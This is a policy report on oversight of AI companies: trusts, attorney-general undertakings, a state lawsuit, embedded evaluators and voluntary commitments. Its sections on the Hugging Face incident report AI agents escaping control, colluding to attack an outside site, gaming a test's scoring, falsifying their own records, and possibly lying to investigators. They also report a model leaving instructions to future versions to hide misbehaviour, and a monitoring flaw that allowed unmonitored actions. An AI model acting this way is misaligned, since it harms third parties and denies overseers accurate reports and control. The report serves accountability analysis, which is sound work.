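Anthropic tried to make the choice of directors independent of its founders and investors. In September 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they can appoint grows to a majority of the board as the company passes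 certain dates and funding milestones.

The trust has used this power to appoint Jay Kreps, a technology executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But trustees cannot halt a model's release themselves; they can only choose directors, who might. There is no public example of the trust or its appointees stopping a launch.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic's description did not give the percentages. The company presented the clause as a failsafe for an experimental structure, which makes some sense because the trustees choose their own successors and could make bad decisions that nobody else could correct. But the clause would also let investors remove the trust's powers in a dispute over a profitable product, if enough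 of them agreed.

Anthropic's largest commercial partners have little formal say. Google owned about 14 percent of the company in early 2025 but had no votes or board seats, according to court documents that The New York Times obtained. Investors can still have a large effect without a vote. In June 2026, Amazon, another major investor, influenced the fate of Fable 5 by telling the White House about a weakness in its safeguards.

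### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. The original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended its structural changes as a response to "intense competition from for-profit companies". Investors were also pressing for a more conventional company structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank thus used staged payment to weaken the non-profit's oversight, which served as a safety structure.

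The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had leverage. OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California, so both could go to court to protect its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

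During the review, the two attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children (Mondaq, *Too Much Chatter?*). OpenAI promised in its final agreement with California to keep reducing risks to teenagers, probably partly because of that letter.

In late October 2025 both officials agreed not to object in return for several undertakings. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarises them, and *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) gives more detail. The main undertakings have important limits.

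| What OpenAI undertook | Limit |
|---|---|
| The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | It keeps this power only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests | The memorandum does not define which decisions count as safety and security |
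| A committee of the non-profit can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's powers, but does not need its consent |
| Within a year, at least two non-profit directors, including the committee's chair, will not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| California gets at least 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's control or mission | The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so he would have to go to court |
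| Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company will report publicly on its mission every year | The memorandum does not specify what the public report must disclose about safety decisions |

These promises are harder to abandon than an ordinary public pledge. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes over it. The memorandum does not set penalties for a breach. One of its odd features is that directors who sit on both boards must have annual training in their duty to the mission, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

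Critics disagreed over how much the attorneys general had won. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged the officials to block the restructuring, still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. But the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, mainly because of the rules on safety decisions.

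The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The stake gives the foundation money for charity but also a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow, although the law and the undertakings require its directors to put the mission first.

### Has the safety committee stopped anything?

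OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release. The company created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the 2025 undertakings, Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get.

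The best evidence of what the committee has done is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk accused them of abandoning the non-profit mission. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had also led to delays on many other occasions. He said he had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes this testimony, found it encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

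This is better evidence of influence over launch dates than the companies' published accounts of government tests, which mention fixes but no delays. Kolter testified under oath, but he has an interest in showing that his committee works. His quoted answer is also consistent with either a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a two-month delay to repair a dangerous model, and the first would be much less significant.

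The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for the committee, which could not have prevented it by halting a release. But the committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models, and it could have asked for changes to the evaluations at several points. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack.

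It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that part-time directors can do this well and found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them supervise the company, although the non-profit has hired staff for its grantmaking. By September 2026, ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named the second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

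The coalition opposed the restructuring and is looking for failures, but most of these points are easy to verify. OpenAI could answer several of them by publishing how the committee works, for instance in the annual report it owes under the memorandum. The question may become more pressing if OpenAI sells shares to the public. With that sale approaching, a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to check whether OpenAI is following the memorandum and whether the foundation's governance is independent enough.

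### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. The suit names as defendants both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that was meant to supervise it.

The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while it removed safeguards, broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

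The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Governments have used it against polluters. California argues that unsafe testing exposes anyone with an internet-connected computer to attack, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. AI testing may be hard to fit into this doctrine, but the claim does not depend on OpenAI having misled anyone.

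The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The penalties could be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations, so the court orders probably matter most.

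Neither claim is for breach of the October 2025 undertakings, and the complaint's introduction does not mention them, although the memorandum names the same court for disputes. The undertakings mostly concern who will make safety decisions and what they may consider. To prove a breach, Bonta would therefore have to show how OpenAI's directors reached decisions about the July tests, for instance that they had put profit ahead of safety. Under consumer law he can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its models did. One clause of the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so it does not prevent him from bringing consumer claims.

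The undertakings might still become relevant, because OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. In his complaint, Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If a court agrees, it will be harder to argue that the meetings with OpenAI's managers gave the state much insight into the company.

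OpenAI disputes this account and objects that the suit singles it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He cited its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) noted that OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot". No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

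### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments can also influence AI companies by buying from them, and the American government has used this leverage against a company's own restrictions. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

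Amodei refused to give way. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. This designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic could therefore lose business from companies that did not object to its terms.

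The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

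The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims.

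Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva reported that, in her reading, the Pentagon could not use this law to blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing limits on its own product. Her distinction matters for safeguards in general, because a supplier that openly refuses certain uses gives the military a chance to buy elsewhere, while one that secretly plants a fault in a product is plainly a danger. The Pentagon could also have declined to renew the contract without restricting anyone else. The majority answered that a model already built into military systems may refuse a task at a critical moment, even if its maker disclosed its limits beforehand.

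The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws and, in part, different questions. Lin looked at why officials had acted, while the appeals court considered whether Claude's restrictions could create a risk under the law it was applying. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review, and the panel delayed the effect of its decision. The ruling still allows other federal agencies to buy Claude.

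## Can evaluators invited into a company check it independently?

Directors and attorneys general learn about OpenAI's safety work mostly from OpenAI's own managers. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months, can look at the underlying evidence. But the company still decides whom to invite and what evaluators may see, and it usually has a say in what they publish.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

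According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside testers assessed GPT-5's skills, such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and checked whether it deceived people. Such testers learn how a model responds to their questions and tasks, but they learn much less about how it came to behave that way.

Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July 2026, the day of the model's public launch, compared it with recent OpenAI models and some pre-release versions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than those models of catastrophic scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's published findings that, during training, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions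 to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Both results can be correct, since Apollo's was only a comparison. But a tester who saw only the finished model would have had little chance of finding those instructions.

An embedded evaluator may be able to use four more kinds of evidence:

- **Checkpoints** are copies of a model saved during training. An evaluator who questions a series of them can work out roughly when a behaviour began.
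- **Training data and rewards** show what the developer taught the model. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone with the training records can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test, he argued, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.
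- **Monitoring records** list suspicious behaviour that the company's own systems noticed, including while its staff were using unreleased models.
- **Staff** can explain how the systems work and tell an evaluator which records are worth reading.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI to review the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses in the system, one of which could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. Someone testing a finished model from outside could not have found such a flaw, because the monitoring system is separate from the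 model.

OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pilot gave the evaluators deep access, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary of the 61-page report they gave OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

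### Five conditions of independence

Financial auditors face similar problems. They work inside the company they are checking, handle its secrets and depend on its staff for documents. US law limits what a company listed on a stock exchange can do to influence its auditor.

| Question | The danger | What US law requires for a listed company's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The company may choose a lenient one | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor |
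| Who pays? | The evaluator may fear losing income | The company pays, but the committee sets the fee, and the auditor may not sell the company many other services |
| Who grants access? | The company may hide the worst evidence | Directors and managers may not mislead or pressure the auditor |
| Who approves publication? | The company may suppress or soften a finding | The auditor writes its own opinion, and the company must file it with its annual accounts |
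| Who can end the work? | The company may dismiss a critical evaluator | The company must announce a dismissal within four business days and disclose recent disagreements |

Auditors are also legally accountable for their work. Investors can sue an audit firm over a misleading opinion in a share offering, and a specialised oversight board inspects the firms. Congress introduced many of these rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

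No comparable federal law protects an AI evaluator. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a non-profit that works on standards for AI audits. He said that AI companies are setting the norms themselves. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," he said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

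In January 2026 Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed a framework for such audits. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The evaluations that companies allowed in 2026 seem closer to the lower end, since they lasted days or months and covered questions the company had agreed to.

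AI evaluators also lack the kind of standards that financial auditors work from. Accounting rules define what counts as revenue or debt, so an auditor can check a company's figures against them. No settled rule defines how much evidence would prove that a model does not secretly work against its developer, so a company and its evaluator could honestly disagree about whether the model had passed.

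### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed public example of an outside investigation inside an AI company began on 29 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described their findings and the conditions they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

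OpenAI first invited the evaluators for two days. After they reported gaps in the evidence, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes this as METR's usual policy.

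OpenAI had said in July that two of its models carried out the attack. The investigators added that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of those agents came from an unreleased research model. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated test was being scored. They also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, affecting about 7 percent of those checked.

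One finding was that the test's creators had unintentionally included many tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the total. This gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. A company can act on a finding like that, for example by removing the impossible tasks before it runs the test again.

OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day. It covered the full two months of the incident but in less depth than METR's 91 pages, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

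They declared several other limits:

1. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from the last week of it. For some earlier events they relied on OpenAI's word.
2. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.
3. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data.
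4. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice.
5. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the report to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

The researchers' reliance on AI for the analysis is probably the most serious limit on what they did examine. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A larger human team with several months would have depended on it less.

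The second item on the list left out the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the Times that the intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Cotra said the team learned about some central matters, such as the complex way the agents had organised themselves, only on its last day. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, its first report would have missed these matters.

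The redactions seem to have done less damage. Except where the report notes otherwise, the investigators judged that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is valuable because the investigators saw the full evidence and are vouching for what remains. Readers of the summary from the July and August pilot have no such assurance.

METR has since called for deeper investigations that would let independent researchers trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months.

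### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, METR said such access should ideally let evaluators use the company's code and infrastructure, including the code that trains its models, much as an employee studying similar questions could, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

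The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

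1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
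4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams running the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that the measures might eventually become law. The text itself set no deadline or penalty and named nobody to monitor compliance, although the signatories added some dates in December. Business Standard pointed out that the text also did not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

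The accord applies to more companies than the September pledges do, and its fourth layer gives an outside evaluator a route to the board, which could help if managers ignored a finding. But the accord doesn't specify how much access the evaluator gets. A company could hire a firm to read its policies and interview a few managers, then claim to have met the third layer, even though this would fall far short of employee-level access.

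The plan to develop common standards could also conflict with competition law. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Without common standards, each company can negotiate different terms with its evaluators, which makes their reports hard to compare.

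Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". By contrast, David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the announcement and the evaluators' statements at length.

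**Apollo Research** will send six researchers to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will give them selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and records of behaviour those systems flagged.

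Apollo intends to publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently after their summer pilot.

Access to staff is more tightly restricted. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential matters through OpenAI. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

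METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It will see checkpoints from the run, samples of the model's work and records from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. The two had also agreed in principle to an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems but were still discussing its scope. ITPro reported that OpenAI expected to publish reports from this first phase of evaluations.

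**Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs after training to see whether a model behaves as intended. Transluce gets selected models, test results and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. It cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to learn about. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 studying how test results affect decisions to release a model.

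**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence that they are safe. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

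Of the published terms, Apollo's give outsiders the best chance of learning about a bad result. METR seems to have more freedom to choose what to investigate, but only within one training run. None of the four has the access that Altman promised in September. All four arrangements are temporary, and OpenAI agreed the scope of each in advance.

### What the other companies have done

According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI appeared to be the first company to put embedded evaluators into practice, although the idea came from Anthropic. Anthropic had earlier given Greenblatt employee-level access for his safety research, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) noted. But this access was for a single researcher and was not a standing check on the company.

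In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer should engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports, and that governments and industry should ensure evaluators have enough funding and access. Funding and access would help with two of the conditions of independence, because an evaluator with secure funding and an established claim to access has less to lose by criticising a company.

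By July 2025, Meta had released the weights of its frontier models, while Google and xAI had released the weights of less advanced ones. Outsiders who have the weights can experiment on a model without asking permission, which is an advantage over a negotiated visit. But the weights don't reveal the training data, the company's monitoring records or how its staff use unreleased models. Apollo also assessed Meta's Muse Spark model in 2026 for sabotage and attempts to undermine oversight.

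All three companies signed the accord, which commits them to an external auditor but does not require them to give anyone employee-level access.

### Can a company simply shut its evaluators out?

Critics of the November agreements say OpenAI has too much control over the people meant to check it. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which staff they speak to. (Mother Jones's parent organisation and The New York Times are both suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) A company that wanted to hide a problem could agree to an evaluation of something else, or send the evaluators to employees who knew little about the problem.

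Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar argument. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation, and the stated reason for firing them was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had seen outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

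Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to an evaluator. Apollo's agreement protects its right to publish unfavourable findings, but that right is of little use if the people who know about a problem are afraid to mention it.

OpenAI can avoid criticism without dismissing an evaluator by letting a short engagement end and choosing someone else for the next one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were unusually open about the pressure on evaluators. They wrote that their work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

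They argue that a limited investigation can still produce important evidence, as theirs did. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, answered their questions and gave them more data when they asked. They said this set a strong precedent. Apollo likewise called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access, and it considers its freedom to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. If OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo can then at least tell readers that there is a gap.

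Companies also have a legitimate reason to restrict visitors. They fear that evaluators could take valuable technical secrets to a rival, CNA reported, citing Reuters. An evaluator may work with several developers in the same year. But supervised devices and confidentiality agreements already address much of this risk, and neither requires the company to choose which employees an evaluator can interview.

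Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected secrecy as an excuse. She told the Times that outside experts inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to give a neutral investigator the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The law gives that agency its access, so an airline cannot negotiate which period its investigators may study.

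None of the November evaluations tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considered the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce's planned study of release decisions comes closest, but it will not begin until 2027.

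## Have companies done what they promised?

Outsiders checking whether AI companies keep their safety promises usually have to rely on what the companies publish. Most large Western developers have signed two sets of promises, one at the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some of these promises leave public evidence, such as a dated report, but outsiders can hardly check the ones about security or private exchanges with governments.

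### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments:

1. test models with internal and external red teams;
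2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish reports on models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
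8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies were to start immediately, but the text sets no deadline for any duty. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

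The scope was also narrow. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text covers only those more powerful overall than any already released, so a company that never led the field would have had to do very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September version instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

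### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already joined the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and xAI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the main deadline.

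That deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. By then each signatory was to publish a frontier safety policy, a framework for handling severe risks. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and describe what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

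They also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models, and to follow a list of current best practices that closely repeats the White House commitments.

The text leaves the companies a lot of discretion. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges this for itself. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

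### Which duties can an outsider check?

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What remains private or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy by February 2025 (Seoul) | Whether it exists, when it appeared and what it covers | Whether staff follow it |
| Report on new models (both) | Whether a report exists, its date and its contents | Whether the company left out bad results, and how soon a report is due |
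| Reward reports of flaws (both) | Whether a reward programme covers AI models | How the company handles the reports |
| Share information about risks (both) | Whether the company belongs to a suitable forum | What the members tell each other |
| Protect model weights (both) | The company's own description of its security | Whether the protections work |
| Protect children and advance privacy (White House) | Whether the company runs any relevant programme | How much would be enough |
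| Hold back a model that is too dangerous (Seoul) | Decisions the company announces | Whether a model crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards were adequate |

The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most for safety and is among the hardest to check. If a company never announces that a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether its models are safe enough, its tests are weak, or its managers decided to launch anyway.

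### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues describe their study of the White House commitments as the first comprehensive one. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording for each, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

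The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the group that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspected that the first signatories' ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, their higher scores partly reflect how little they had to change.

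The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 percent. That average is inflated because half the companies did not make models that generate audio or images, and most of those received full marks automatically. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84 percent, higher than for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is 17 percent or 23 percent. The paper gives both figures, which differ only because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table of results. Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34 percent, even though a company has every reason to advertise a reward it wants people to claim.

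A company may have scored low because it didn't act or because it didn't disclose what it had done. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only the commitment to report on models required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their weight security in detail. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points for it, so the others could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

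The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average therefore means that companies published evidence of some relevant action on about half the indicators, not that they kept about half their promises.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

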